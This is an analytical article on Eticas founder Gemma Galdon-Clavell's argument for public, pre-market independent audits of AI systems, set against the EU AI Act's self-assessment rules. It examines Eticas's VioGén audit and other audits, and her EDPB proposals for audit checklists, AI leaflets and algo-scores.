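# Eticas and Gemma Galdon-Clavell's case for independent audits under the EU AI Act

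## Who checks an AI system under the EU AI Act, and who Eticas are

Gemma Galdon-Clavell, founder of the Barcelona-based audit group Eticas, argues that outsiders should audit AI systems that affect people before those systems reach the market, and that the results should be public. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, instead leaves most developers of such systems to check their own systems.

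The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some uses of AI, and its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit, policing and public benefits. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system in its own work. If a city buys a tool for screening benefit claims, the city is the deployer and the firm that sold the tool is the provider. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The disagreement is over who should carry out this assessment and who may read the result.

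### Eticas and the kinds of audit

Eticas is the name of both a non-profit foundation and a business that sells audits to clients. The Eticas Foundation's *Community-Led AI Audits* lists the foundation's published work, including audits of Serbia's partly automated welfare register, of the ride-hailing apps Uber, Bolt and Cabify, and of how TikTok and YouTube treat migrants. It also lists audits of two public systems in Spain: RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prison inmates will reoffend, and VioGén, which rates the danger to victims of gender-based violence. The foundation's auditors work with the people a system affects, reconstruct its behaviour from outside, and post their data on GitHub.

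Auditors classify audits by their relationship to the organisation they examine. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party audit, outsiders examine it under a contract with the organisation, which can give them access to its code, data and staff. A third-party auditor has no contract with the organisation. Some third-party audits are adversarial, meaning the auditors work without the developer's cooperation and infer what they can from the system's effects. A contract usually gives auditors better access but makes them somewhat less independent. Second-party and third-party audits both count as external, so a demand for "external audits" leaves open who pays for them.

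EU law uses "third party" more loosely. The Act defines a conformity assessment body as one that performs "third-party conformity assessment activities" (quoted from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A notified body is a conformity assessment body that a member state has designated. The provider applies to it and pays it, so its work is a second-party audit by the definitions above, although it has to meet legal standards of competence and impartiality that don't apply to an ordinary consultant. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note that several legal scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with providers. The four work at Germany's national accreditation body, which vets outside assessors. They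 criticise what the assessors examine, but don't share the view that the assessors themselves are the weak point.

### Internal control

Article 43 of the Act sets out who carries out the conformity assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, but in Article 43 it replaced only paragraph 3, on products that safety law already covers. Article 43's rules for AI used in hiring, credit, policing and benefits have not changed since 2024.

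Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI under eight points. Point 1 covers biometrics, and points 2 to 8 cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts. According to the European Commission's official online copy of *Article 43*, the only procedure for points 2 to 8 is internal control, which does not involve a notified body.

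A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants assesses its own product under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. It first verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products, complies with Article 17 of the Act. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Finally, it verifies that the design process and the arrangements for monitoring the software after sale are consistent with that documentation. The firm then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark, and may start selling. The assessment covers documents and procedures, and it relies on the firm's own account of any tests it has run on the software.

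The provider goes through these steps once. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI has no equivalent of the recurring surveillance that a notified body carries out. They consider this a serious gap for AI in particular, because a system that keeps learning can become less accurate or more biased in use, and a single inspection of an opaque system establishes little about it. Providers must still monitor their systems after sale, and a substantial modification triggers a new assessment, although changes to a learning system that the provider planned and documented in advance do not.

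The EU could move these systems to outside assessment without passing a new law. Article 43(6) lets the European Commission extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to points 2 to 8. The Commission must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra work.

### The notified-body route

Biometrics is the only category in Annex III for which the Act ever requires a notified body. It covers remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and systems that sort people by biometric traits or infer their emotions. The provider may still choose internal control if it has fully applied either harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them, called "common specifications". Harmonised standards are European technical standards that turn the legal requirements into specifications. The provider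 must use a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied the standards only in part, or if it has not applied common specifications that were available. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body examines the restricted part.

Jacobs and colleagues describe the standards as still pending. If neither standards nor common specifications are ready when the duties begin, every provider of a new biometric system will need an outside assessment. Once they are ready, a provider that follows them in full can check its own system instead.

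Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation of each AI system. It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can access the trained model, including its parameters, only if it makes a reasoned request and shows that all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It then issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. After that, it audits the quality management system periodically, may test the AI system again, and gives the audit report to the provider.

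The provider may normally choose any notified body, but it must declare that it has not filed the same application with another. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

The Digital Omnibus adds a second exception, for systems supervised by the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Broadly, these are systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they are built on, and systems built into very large online platforms. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The provider still pays the notified body directly but does not choose it. This exception covers few of the systems in Annex III, since most of those never need an outside assessment.

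### AI inside regulated products

A third route applies to AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, for which EU safety law already requires an assessment. The provider follows the procedure in the product law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. Jacobs and colleagues mapped these procedures before the Omnibus became law and found that some of them were incomplete. For instance, a manufacturer could have an outside body examine a specimen of the product and then confirm for itself that production matched the specimen, without anyone assessing its quality management system. The Commission had proposed to add that assessment but drop the AI Act's technical checks. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would replace one gap with another, because some products would then pass based only on the manufacturer's procedures.

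The final text of paragraph 3 meets the objection by requiring an assessment of the quality management system, the technical checks, and continuing surveillance. A manufacturer may still avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards where product law allows it, but only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Machinery no longer follows this route. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

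Jacobs and colleagues identified another gap that remains. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law governing that product requires an outside assessment. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt from this requirement, even when an error could kill the patient, so the AI in them is not classed as high-risk.

### When the duties begin

The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The postponement covers the rules on classification, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not cover Article 43, which governs conformity assessment, but there is little to assess until the requirements apply.

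Systems already on the market before those dates stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A provider that sold one unit of a type and model before then may keep selling others without a new assessment as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes. A welfare or policing tool now in use could therefore run for almost four more years before anyone has to assess it under the Act.

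### What the public can read

Providers must enter their high-risk systems in an EU database, most of which the public can search for free. The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, which incorporates the July amendments, lists the contents of an entry, including the system's name and purpose, a "basic and concise description" of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, the instructions for use and the declaration of conformity. If a notified body took part, the provider adds a copy of the certificate, which states the conclusions of the examination. Public authorities that deploy a system also register, and add summaries of their assessments of its effects on fundamental rights and data protection.

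The database does not include the technical documentation, the test results or the notified body's audit reports. A reader can learn that the provider of a hiring tool has declared it compliant, but not how often the tool rejects women or older applicants, unless the provider chooses to include such figures. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section, where the entry leaves out the certificate and the description of data and logic. Market surveillance authorities can demand the underlying documents. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain them through the market surveillance authorities when their mandates require it. Journalists, researchers and people assessed by a system have no comparable right to these documents.

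### Systems that providers exempt

A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk, even though its use appears in Annex III. Article 6(3) allows this where the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system has to meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type; it improves the result of work that a person has already completed; it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement; or it does preparatory work for an assessment. However, according to the text that the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, a system that profiles people, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate them automatically, is always high-risk.

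The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification starts from the purpose the provider specifies. This gives providers a reason to describe their systems modestly. The law firm Gowling WLG reports in *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* that, under the draft, disclaimers and narrow descriptions will not help a provider whose system people will realistically use for high-risk purposes.

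A provider that exempts its system must document its reasoning before marketing the system and must still register it. The Omnibus kept both duties but shortened the registration entry. Statewatch's *Annex II*, an earlier version of the list of required information, includes two items since removed: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, and the member states where the system is available. The public can now see which condition a provider relies on, but not the argument for it. The European Union justified the cut as a way to reduce costs without weakening protection. The saving can only be small, since the provider still has to write out its full reasoning, and the cut makes it harder for outsiders to spot a weak claim and alert the authorities.

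Under *Article 80*, as copied on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, a market surveillance authority evaluates a system when the authority has sufficient reason to think that the provider misclassified it. If the system proves to be high-risk, the authority orders the provider to bring it into compliance and sets a deadline. Providers that miss the deadline face fines, as do those that misclassified a system to avoid the requirements. Authorities may use the database to choose which systems to check. The AI Office has similar powers over the systems it supervises and may appoint independent outside auditors. These checks happen after a system is on the market, at the authority's initiative.

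### The Digital Services Act

EU law already requires independent audits of large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous twelve months, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must publish the audit report and explain how it will respond to any criticism, but it may remove confidential information from the report.

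A video platform thus faces more regular outside scrutiny than the provider of a system that ranks job applicants or screens benefit claims. The model still falls short of what Galdon-Clavell wants, because the audits start only once the service is running, and they examine whether a company complies with platform law, not whether a particular AI system is sound. The company also chooses and pays the auditors, which makes these second-party audits. The two laws now overlap when a very large platform contains an AI system. The European Union made the platform's risk assessments and yearly audits the "first point of entry" for assessing that system.

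## The case for mandatory audits, 2021 to 2023

Galdon-Clavell argued for mandatory audits in *Actors' views* (2022), an interview with the French digital policy think tank Renaissance Numérique, while the European Parliament was still discussing the draft Act. The interview began with VioGén, a tool Spanish police use to score the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will suffer it again. Eticas had published an audit of VioGén in March 2022.

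### The argument of September 2022

Galdon-Clavell's case started from weak enforcement of existing law. She said the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already requires organisations to justify automated systems and assess their proportionality and impact, but "those things are not being done". Supervisors often lack the tools and resources to act, so people have rights only in theory. She expected the AI Act to repeat the problem, and could not understand why "the regulator continues to trust words instead of planning for actions and facts".

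She also objected that the draft's risk tiers misclassified many systems, rating some too low and others too high. She still welcomed the high-risk category, because it would impose controls on some systems that had passed as harmless. Her second objection was that the text was too coarse for engineers to turn into real oversight. She named no misclassified system or unworkable clause, so neither objection is easy to test.

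Her remedy was to require an audit, with public results, before any AI system reaches the market. A rule for every system avoids the problem of misplaced tiers, though it would also cover trivial software. It does less about enforcement, because someone would have to enforce the audit requirement too. Publishing the results helps, because a journalist or a competitor can notice a missing or superficial audit without waiting for a regulator. The complaint about coarse rules would remain, because auditors also need precise criteria. Galdon-Clavell called audits only one part of the regulation needed.

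She compared audits to seatbelts, a fix that made cars safer and more usable, and said that current AI systems were like cars without seatbelts or brakes. The comparison supports her view that safeguards need not stop a technology. But an audit, unlike a seatbelt, protects people only if somebody acts on its findings. Researchers can also count the lives that seatbelts save, and she offered no such evidence for audits. A closer parallel is the approval that a national authority must give a new car model before it is sold in the EU. She did not describe the pass mark that an AI audit would need to have that force, or an authority able to refuse approval.

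### Self-assessment

Galdon-Clavell did not mention conformity assessment or self-assessment in the interview, although the draft already left most high-risk systems to internal control. She came closer to the subject in January 2025, when she and two colleagues wrote an Eticas Foundation paper on community-led audits. They credited independent auditors with helping to remove "misaligned incentives in developer self-reporting". This is a direct objection to relying on developers' accounts of their own systems, but the paper does not discuss the AI Act.

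Galdon-Clavell's opposition to internal control follows from her general demand for outside auditors and public results. Even what Eticas calls an "internal" audit is a second-party audit, so a provider's check of its own product would not qualify. The notified-body route would bring in an outsider but would not meet her demand for public results, since the public would see only the certificate.

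The demand leaves open who chooses and pays the auditor. A second-party audit would satisfy it if the provider had to publish the results. Iliyana Nalbantova, then a researcher at Eticas, said in Computer Weekly's *Eticas outlines approach to ‘adversarial’ algorithmic auditing* that the method matters more than who carries out the audit. She was explaining why journalists and affected communities could become auditors, but taken literally, her remark would also allow developers to be auditors if they followed the right method.

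### How VioGén works and why Eticas audited it from outside

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 for the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes the version then in use. When a woman filed a complaint, an officer marked 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software added up preset weights for the indicators present and converted the total into one of five risk levels: "unappreciated", low, medium, high or extreme. The level determined what police protection she received and how soon she was reassessed, which was within 72 hours for extreme risk and within 60 days for low risk. Officers could raise the level but not lower it. From 2019, a second scale ran in parallel to estimate the risk of homicide.

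Eticas first asked the ministry for information and a meeting in 2018, and got the meeting only after a member of Congress intervened. In later meetings it offered a free, confidential audit from the inside. Officials welcomed the idea but never acted on it, and the ministry did not release the data behind the model. In 2021 Eticas began an adversarial audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived domestic violence.

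### What the audit found

An interviewer experienced in gender violence spoke by phone to 31 women from the foundation's network. All had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021 in Andalusia, Valencia, Madrid or Galicia. Seven lawyers answered an online questionnaire, and two representatives of the foundation gave interviews.

More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it in shock, soon after an assault, and one had an anxiety attack during it and went to hospital. About a third never learned their risk level. 48% of the women described their experience with the system as negative, 32% as mixed and 19% as positive. All seven lawyers had little trust in the system.

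These interviews are good evidence that particular failures happen, but not of how common they are, because the sample was small and the women were recruited through a survivors' organisation. Eticas acknowledged that the results do not generalise. Interviews also cannot show whether the tool's weights are biased or whether officers would judge risk better without it.

For a statistical test, Eticas used a public record of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners. About 475 of the killings took place between 2009 and 2019 in regions that used VioGén. Only 126 of these women had gone to the police, so roughly 73% never received a score. Of the 126, 55 had a protection order. Eticas treated the other 71 as false negatives, cases of real danger that the system missed. It calculated recall, the share of real cases caught, as 55/126, or 0.44.

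Judges grant protection orders, and the record contains no VioGén scores. Eticas recognised that its data reflected the whole system, including the courts, but still concluded that VioGén gave women without children lower scores. It based that conclusion on 21 childless women, six of whom had protection orders, and 100 mothers, 48 of whom had them. The reported gap of 44% is relative; the absolute difference is about 19 percentage points. A chi-squared test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.10, so chance could plausibly explain the difference.

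Studying only women who were killed also lowers measured recall. If protection saves a woman's life, she does not appear in the record, so the figure understates how often the system recognises danger. The homicide scale began only in March 2019, so the record could hardly be used to test it.

In a 2025 article, Morondo Taramundi wrote that VioGén had rated a high number of murdered women at medium or low risk. But about 99% of active cases in 2021 had a rating of medium or below, so some killings would fall in that group even if the tool predicted well.

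Eticas also reported that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" scores as the police have the resources to handle. Its evidence is that the developers took available resources into account when they set the thresholds. However, later figures do not suggest a fixed quota. The share of active cases rated medium or higher rose from about 6% in 2015 to 13% in 2021, and the number of these cases rose from some 3,000 to almost 9,000. Eticas put the 2021 share at one woman in seven, though it is closer to one in eight.

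### Making officers explain their decisions

Eticas concluded that VioGén was in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight. Officers left its score unchanged in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 thesis that Eticas cites. But that figure was already eight years old, and it does not prove that officers trusted the score blindly. They fill in the questionnaire themselves and may agree with the result.

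Galdon-Clavell told Renaissance Numérique that officers should have to justify their decision in a report whether they accept or reject a score. Officers did not have to explain accepting a score, she said, so an overworked officer would tend to approve it even while disagreeing. Her proposal would make both choices equal work, and she said officers would need time for it. The audit recommended the same requirement, partly because written reasons would help judges interpret the scores. The requirement would remove the incentive to approve without thinking, but VioGén had produced more than three million assessments by 2019, and officers short of time could paste in standard wording.

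### The ministry's response

In November 2022 Eticas filed a freedom of information request for VioGén's technical specification, anonymised data, audit reports, data protection impact assessment and procedures for contesting decisions. The ministry refused most of it, and Eticas complained to Spain's transparency council, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno. The council's August 2023 ruling, *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023), sets out both sides.

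The ministry declined to evaluate what it called the "supposed" external audit, saying it could not assess where the data came from or whether the results were scientifically reliable. It also maintained that VioGén used no AI, only a simple algorithm of a kind used since the nineteenth century. It had never carried out an impact assessment, and argued that the law required one only for new or modified data processing. This is an example of the gap Galdon-Clavell had described, although the ministry relied on a separate law on police data and denied that the GDPR applied.

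The council ordered the ministry to hand over the technical specification within ten working days. It rejected the requests for documents that the ministry said did not exist, and said it had no authority to decide whether the law required them. Eticas had not appealed the refusal to release the anonymised data.

The idea of an outside audit also reached parliament. In 2023 the conservative People's Party, then in opposition, announced that its interior spokeswoman, Ana Vázquez, had urged the government to carry one out (Grupo Popular, *Ana Vázquez insta al Gobierno a realizar una auditoría externa*).

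### VioGén under the AI Act

The Act covers VioGén only if VioGén is an AI system. In March 2023 Eticas told the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno that VioGén was one because it made predictions using techniques listed in the draft Act, which included statistical approaches. The final Act has no such list and defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions. Its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

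VioGén, as Eticas described it, is close to that boundary. The developers of the earlier version built their model on 60% of a sample of 3,907 cases and tested it on the rest, but experts gave extra weight to some indicators. In use, the software adds up fixed weights and does not learn. The use of data to derive weights is a reason to count it as AI, but a regulator who accepted the ministry's view would treat it as ordinary arithmetic, outside the Act. Eticas itself had been inconsistent, writing in the audit that machine learning would turn VioGén into "an Artificial Intelligence model".

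If VioGén does count, it fits point 6 of Annex III, which covers law enforcement tools, including those that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. The exemption for minor tools would be hard to claim, since VioGén evaluates individuals from personal data and its score affects their protection. Point 6 systems fall under internal control, which means the provider assesses its own system. The provider would be the ministry, which had VioGén developed and put it into service.

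The Act would still bring some improvement by requiring the ministry to document the system's accuracy, data and human oversight, and the police, as deployer, to assess its effects on fundamental rights. But the public would not see VioGén's entry in the EU database. The transparency council's order to release the technical specification gave outsiders more information than the Act would. The ministry may also benefit from the August 2030 deadline for systems that public authorities already use.

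In 2022, Galdon-Clavell said it would be positive if adding machine learning to VioGén made the system high-risk and led to strict oversight. Under the final AI Act, however, the high-risk classification would not require an outside auditor.

### The 2023 guide to adversarial audits

In 2023, Eticas published its *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide*, which presents a general method based on its experience with VioGén and other systems. The guide is meant for researchers, journalists, civil society groups and affected people.

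Auditors begin by choosing a system that has a social impact and that they can observe. They study its context, identify the people and organisations involved, and check whether they can legally obtain enough data. Next they form alliances with affected communities and settle the research questions and methods. They then collect and analyse the data and recommend remedies to developers and regulators. The order can change, and some steps may be unnecessary.

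Eticas offers seven ways to collect evidence and advises auditors to combine methods for observing the system with methods for examining its effects on people.

| Method | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source code audit | Reads the code and training data | Few developers publish them, and some harms appear only in use |
| Scraping | Sends repeated queries and records the results | Automated queries may be illegal, and platforms may detect them |
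| Sock puppet | Creates accounts that imitate different users | The accounts lack real users' cookies |
| Crowdsourcing | Gathers data that users donate | Samples are rarely representative |
| Experimental user audit | Has real people use the system under set conditions | Recruitment is hard, so tests stay small |
| Comparative output audit | Compares predictions with outcomes, or one system with another | Developers seldom disclose the outputs |
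| Ethnographic audit | Interviews and observes affected people | It may not settle whether the system is biased |

An audit of Azul, a virtual assistant from the insurer Zurich Seguros, shows how auditors choose a method. Azul estimates a person's age, body mass index and smoking status from their face and quotes a price for life insurance. It needs a live person in front of a camera, and the company discloses nothing about its models, which ruled out code review, scraping and fake accounts. Eticas first ran a pilot on public photographs and found that facial recognition software performed worse on people with Down syndrome. It then designed an experiment with 20 participants who had Down syndrome and 20 who did not, matched on characteristics such as age. The experiment was still collecting data when the guide appeared.

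The guide describes the VioGén audit as a combination of interviews and a comparative output audit. Eticas compared protection orders with homicides, although the guide says the audit compared the algorithm's risk scores with what happened to the women. A reader who copied the method from the guide alone could miss this substitution, which is the main weakness of the statistical results.

Adversarial audits also cannot provide the pre-market check that Galdon-Clavell wants. They depend on observing a system's effects, so they can start only once the system is in use. An audit before release needs the developer's cooperation or a law that compels access.

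### Audits of ride-hailing apps, YouTube and TikTok

Eticas audited Uber, Bolt and Cabify with Taxi Project and Observatorio TAS, two groups from the taxi and platform-work sector. The taxi sector competes with these apps. They scraped fares on selected routes in Madrid and Andalusia and interviewed drivers. Eticas found that Uber's prices moved with those of Cabify and Bolt on some routes, which it interpreted as possible collusion, although shared peaks in demand could have the same effect. It also found that fares tended to be higher in poorer neighbourhoods. Cabify told Computer Weekly that it sets its prices independently. For YouTube, Eticas analysed the thumbnails of popular and recommended videos about migrants and refugees, compared results for Canada and the UK and for a "migrant" and a "non-migrant" account, and showed early results to people with migrant backgrounds. It concluded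 that YouTube's portrayal was dehumanising. Thumbnails typically showed migrants as large groups of non-white people with hidden faces, and refugees more often as small groups of white people with visible faces. YouTube's reply, that it bans hate speech, did not address the choice of images. On TikTok, Eticas used nine automated accounts with different attitudes to migration, in US cities of different political leanings, to collect 1,620 recommended videos around the 2022 midterm elections. Political content about migration was almost absent, whatever the account's attitude or location. Earlier investigations by the Wall Street Journal and NewsGuard had found that TikTok quickly picked up users' political interests, and Eticas suggested that the algorithm had changed since then. According to Patricia Vázquez Pérez, then Eticas's head of communications, none of the companies it audited offered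 to open its code for an internal audit afterwards.

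## Audit tools for European and Spanish authorities, 2021 to 2026

Adversarial audits are a fallback when a developer refuses access. Galdon-Clavell's other method, the end-to-end socio-technical audit, depends on the developer's cooperation. She set it out in a project for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The board launched the project at the initiative of Spain's authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD). According to the EDPB's *AI Auditing* page, she completed it in February 2023. In mid-2024 the board published the three resulting papers: a checklist for auditors, and proposals for two public labels, the "AI leaflet" and the "algo-score".

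The EDPB commissioned the papers through a programme that hires outside experts. Each paper carries a notice that its views are the author's and that the board does not guarantee its accuracy. The papers do not bind companies or authorities.

### The checklist

*Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon-Clavell, 2023) describes an audit as a repeated exchange between the auditors and the development team. The auditors examine a system where it is used, with the data it processes and the people it affects. One passage limits the checklist to machine learning, but another extends the method to any system that makes decisions about people from known data, including conventional software. The wider version would cover VioGén even if the Interior Ministry is right that VioGén contains no AI.

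The audit starts with a model card, a short document on how a model was trained and tested. In it, the developer gives the system's purpose, suppliers, data sources and variables, its results for protected groups, and the ways people can challenge a decision. The auditor also records which supporting documents exist, such as a data protection impact assessment or an ethics board's approval, and asks for a reason if any are missing. At this step, an auditor would have found that the ministry never made an impact assessment for VioGén.

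The next step is the system map, which separates the model from the system and the process around it. In a ride-hailing service, the model might predict demand, while the system is the whole app, including its interface and data feeds. The process runs from the first input to the final decision and what people do with it. The auditor can draft the map from the model card, and the developers then correct and complete it.

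For data protection authorities, Galdon-Clavell adds well over a hundred questions, grouped under headings that mostly cite GDPR articles. An inspector checks, for instance, whether contracts divide responsibility for personal data, whether the developer knows the rates of false positives and false negatives, and whether people can request human review of a decision. Most of the questions are about whether a document or procedure exists. A provider that assesses itself under the AI Act reviews much the same kind of evidence, so the checklist's benefit comes mainly from having an outsider review that evidence and from the tests that follow.

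The third step is to look for "moments" at which bias can enter. Galdon-Clavell traces a chain from the world to data, then to a population, a sample, variables, patterns, predictions and decisions, and back to the world. In a hiring tool, past records may contain few women, the developer may turn career breaks into a variable, and recruiters may follow the ranking without thinking. She argues that most studies concentrate on historical bias and comparisons between groups, and so miss problems elsewhere in the chain. She also lists 17 sources of bias, among them "selection bias" and "automation bias", but defines few of them, so two auditors could easily classify the same defect differently.

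Galdon-Clavell demands that audits take place before a system reaches the market, but the last steps of this chain, in which predictions become decisions and decisions affect people, happen only once somebody uses the system. Before release, an auditor can examine the training data and run laboratory tests or a trial, but has to estimate how recruiters or police officers will treat the scores in everyday work. Her follow-up audits would cover some of this later.

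### A worked bias test

Galdon-Clavell accepts that an inspector may not have time to examine every moment and source of bias. At a minimum, the inspector should define the protected groups, compare the system's output with a benchmark, check whether the training data represent the population, and calculate measures of fairness. She suggests starting with two. If p1 and p2 are the shares of two groups that receive a given outcome, then:

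- risk difference = p1 − p2
- risk ratio = p1 / p2

Suppose a hypothetical hiring tool shortlists 200 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men, or shares of 0.20 and 0.30. The risk difference is −0.10, which means the tool shortlists ten fewer women than men for every hundred applicants from each group. The risk ratio is 0.67, which means it shortlists women at two-thirds of the rate for men.

An auditor needs both measures because the same difference can correspond to very different ratios. Rates of 2% and 12% also differ by ten percentage points, but their ratio is 0.17, compared with 0.89 for rates of 80% and 90%. Neither measure reflects sample size. Shortlisting two of ten women and three of ten men would produce the same −0.10 and 0.67, but chance could easily explain that gap. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.14 to −0.06,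 so chance is an unlikely explanation.

These numbers are still not enough to tell whether the tool is unfair. Suppose that 250 of the women and 375 of the men were qualified, and that the tool shortlisted only qualified people. It would then have picked 80% of the qualified applicants in each group. The tool fails "demographic parity", which requires equal selection rates, but satisfies "equal opportunity", which requires equal rates among the qualified. Galdon-Clavell lists both measures. She advises auditors to choose according to the system's transparency and complexity and the stage they are inspecting, which does not help when two suitable measures conflict. The count of qualified applicants may also come from biased records, in which case the equal 80% rates would be weak evidence that the tool is fair.

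She also sets no ratio at which a system fails. She treats a disparity as a reason to question the developers and investigate further. To pass, a system must have dealt with "impact, proportionality, participation" and means of redress, but she leaves the auditor to judge how well it has done so. She therefore still hasn't supplied the pass mark that was missing from her 2022 comparison with seatbelts.

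Galdon-Clavell acknowledges a further limit of audits. They start from an existing system, so they do not prompt anyone to ask whether it should exist. Her questions on proportionality partly address this by having inspectors check whether the developer compared AI with other options, including ones that pose less risk to people's rights. But inspectors look only for evidence that the developer made the comparison. An audit could find a benefits-screening tool accurate and well documented without settling whether a city should score claimants at all.

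### Adversarial checks and reports

The last step is an optional adversarial audit once the system is in use. Galdon-Clavell highly recommends it for high-risk systems and for "unsupervised" ones, which find patterns in data without labelled examples. Some harmful variables appear only in real use, and the audit can also verify what the developers told the auditors. The earlier steps rely heavily on the developers' information, so making this check optional weakens the method when a developer has something to hide.

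The audit produces three kinds of report. An internal report, which the developer need not publish, records the process, the problems found and the fixes made or proposed. A public report describes the system, the audit method, the fixes and any further recommendations, and includes a proposal for when and how to repeat the audit. Periodic reports show whether the developer has kept testing for bias and correcting it. Unlike financial auditors, these auditors propose fixes and monitor them, which raises a question about their independence.

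Galdon-Clavell insists that every audit should result in a public document, but her description of that document does not expressly require it to include the test results or the problems originally found. A developer could follow it by publishing a list of improvements without revealing how badly the system had treated a group beforehand. Readers would still learn more than they will from the EU database about most high-risk systems, but perhaps not enough to judge the audit.

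### AI leaflets

*Proposal for AI leaflets* (Galdon-Clavell, 2023) adapts the leaflet that comes with a medicine for AI systems. Galdon-Clavell argues that organisations that buy AI often have to rely on marketing claims and may be legally responsible if the product discriminates. A leaflet would give buyers, regulators and the public a standard set of facts when the system is released. She wants technical teams to write it, because in her experience lawyers often write data protection impact assessments without access to the technical processes or the skills to assess them.

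The template has the same six groups of information as the model card in her checklist, but it covers the whole chain of suppliers, whereas an ordinary model card describes only the model. The developer states which uses the system was not designed for, how people handle its outputs, and how often they change its decisions. The developer also reports error rates, the rate at which the system selects or scores each protected group, and the number and outcome of appeals. If a hiring tool selects women less often than their share of the population would suggest, the developer has to justify the gap. The EU database does not require any of these figures, so the leaflet would give the public information it now lacks.

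A completed leaflet would not establish that its figures are true. The template has a field for whether an internal or independent body has audited the system, with a link to any results, but a developer can complete the leaflet without an audit. Galdon-Clavell's own account of medical history supports a stricter rule, because in both of its examples the protection came from a regulator that could keep a drug off the market. After Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people in the United States, a 1938 law required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. The US regulator later refused to approve thalidomide because the manufacturer had not supplied basic safety data, while in Europe the drug severely harmed thousands of babies.

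Galdon-Clavell calls leaflets imperfect but good enough, and says audits must complement them because many AI systems change. She recommends consulting experts and running pilots with industry before fixing the format. She is less clear about who the leaflets are for, since she wants the information to be accessible to the general public but describes the leaflet as technical and meant for a "tech-savvy audience". She proposes the algo-score for everyone else.

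### Algo-scores

An algo-score would grade an AI system with a letter, like the energy label on a fridge. Galdon-Clavell (2023), in *Proposal for Algo-scores*, first considered Nutri-Score, the A-to-E label for food, as a model. She rejected it because good ingredients can offset bad ones, and she thought many people would object to an AI score that let good practice in one area make up for bad practice in another. She also examined an AI ethics label that a group at Germany's Bertelsmann Stiftung proposed in 2019. It rates six values separately and sets minimum requirements, but she found that it had seen little uptake and was somewhat removed from legal compliance.

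Her score has three levels. The first is governance, such as appointing responsible officers, following technical standards and documenting risk assessments. The second is the model's fairness and performance, and the third is monitoring after release, including regular bias audits, incident reports and redress. AI has no agreed unit like the watt, which energy labels can use, so developers would move up the scale by completing tasks and producing documents. This makes the score easier to calculate, but a high letter could reflect thorough paperwork more than fair results. She also sets no minimum for each level, so a strong result on one could offset a weak result on another, which she rejected in Nutri-Score.

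A developer could add up to three plus signs to its letter by going beyond its obligations. It could earn one by having an independent auditor verify its information, by putting the source documents in an open repository, or by giving outside researchers access to its data. Because independent verification is optional, a system could carry a good letter based on claims that no outsider had checked. The bias audits in the third level do not rule this out, because Galdon-Clavell does not specify who must carry them out.

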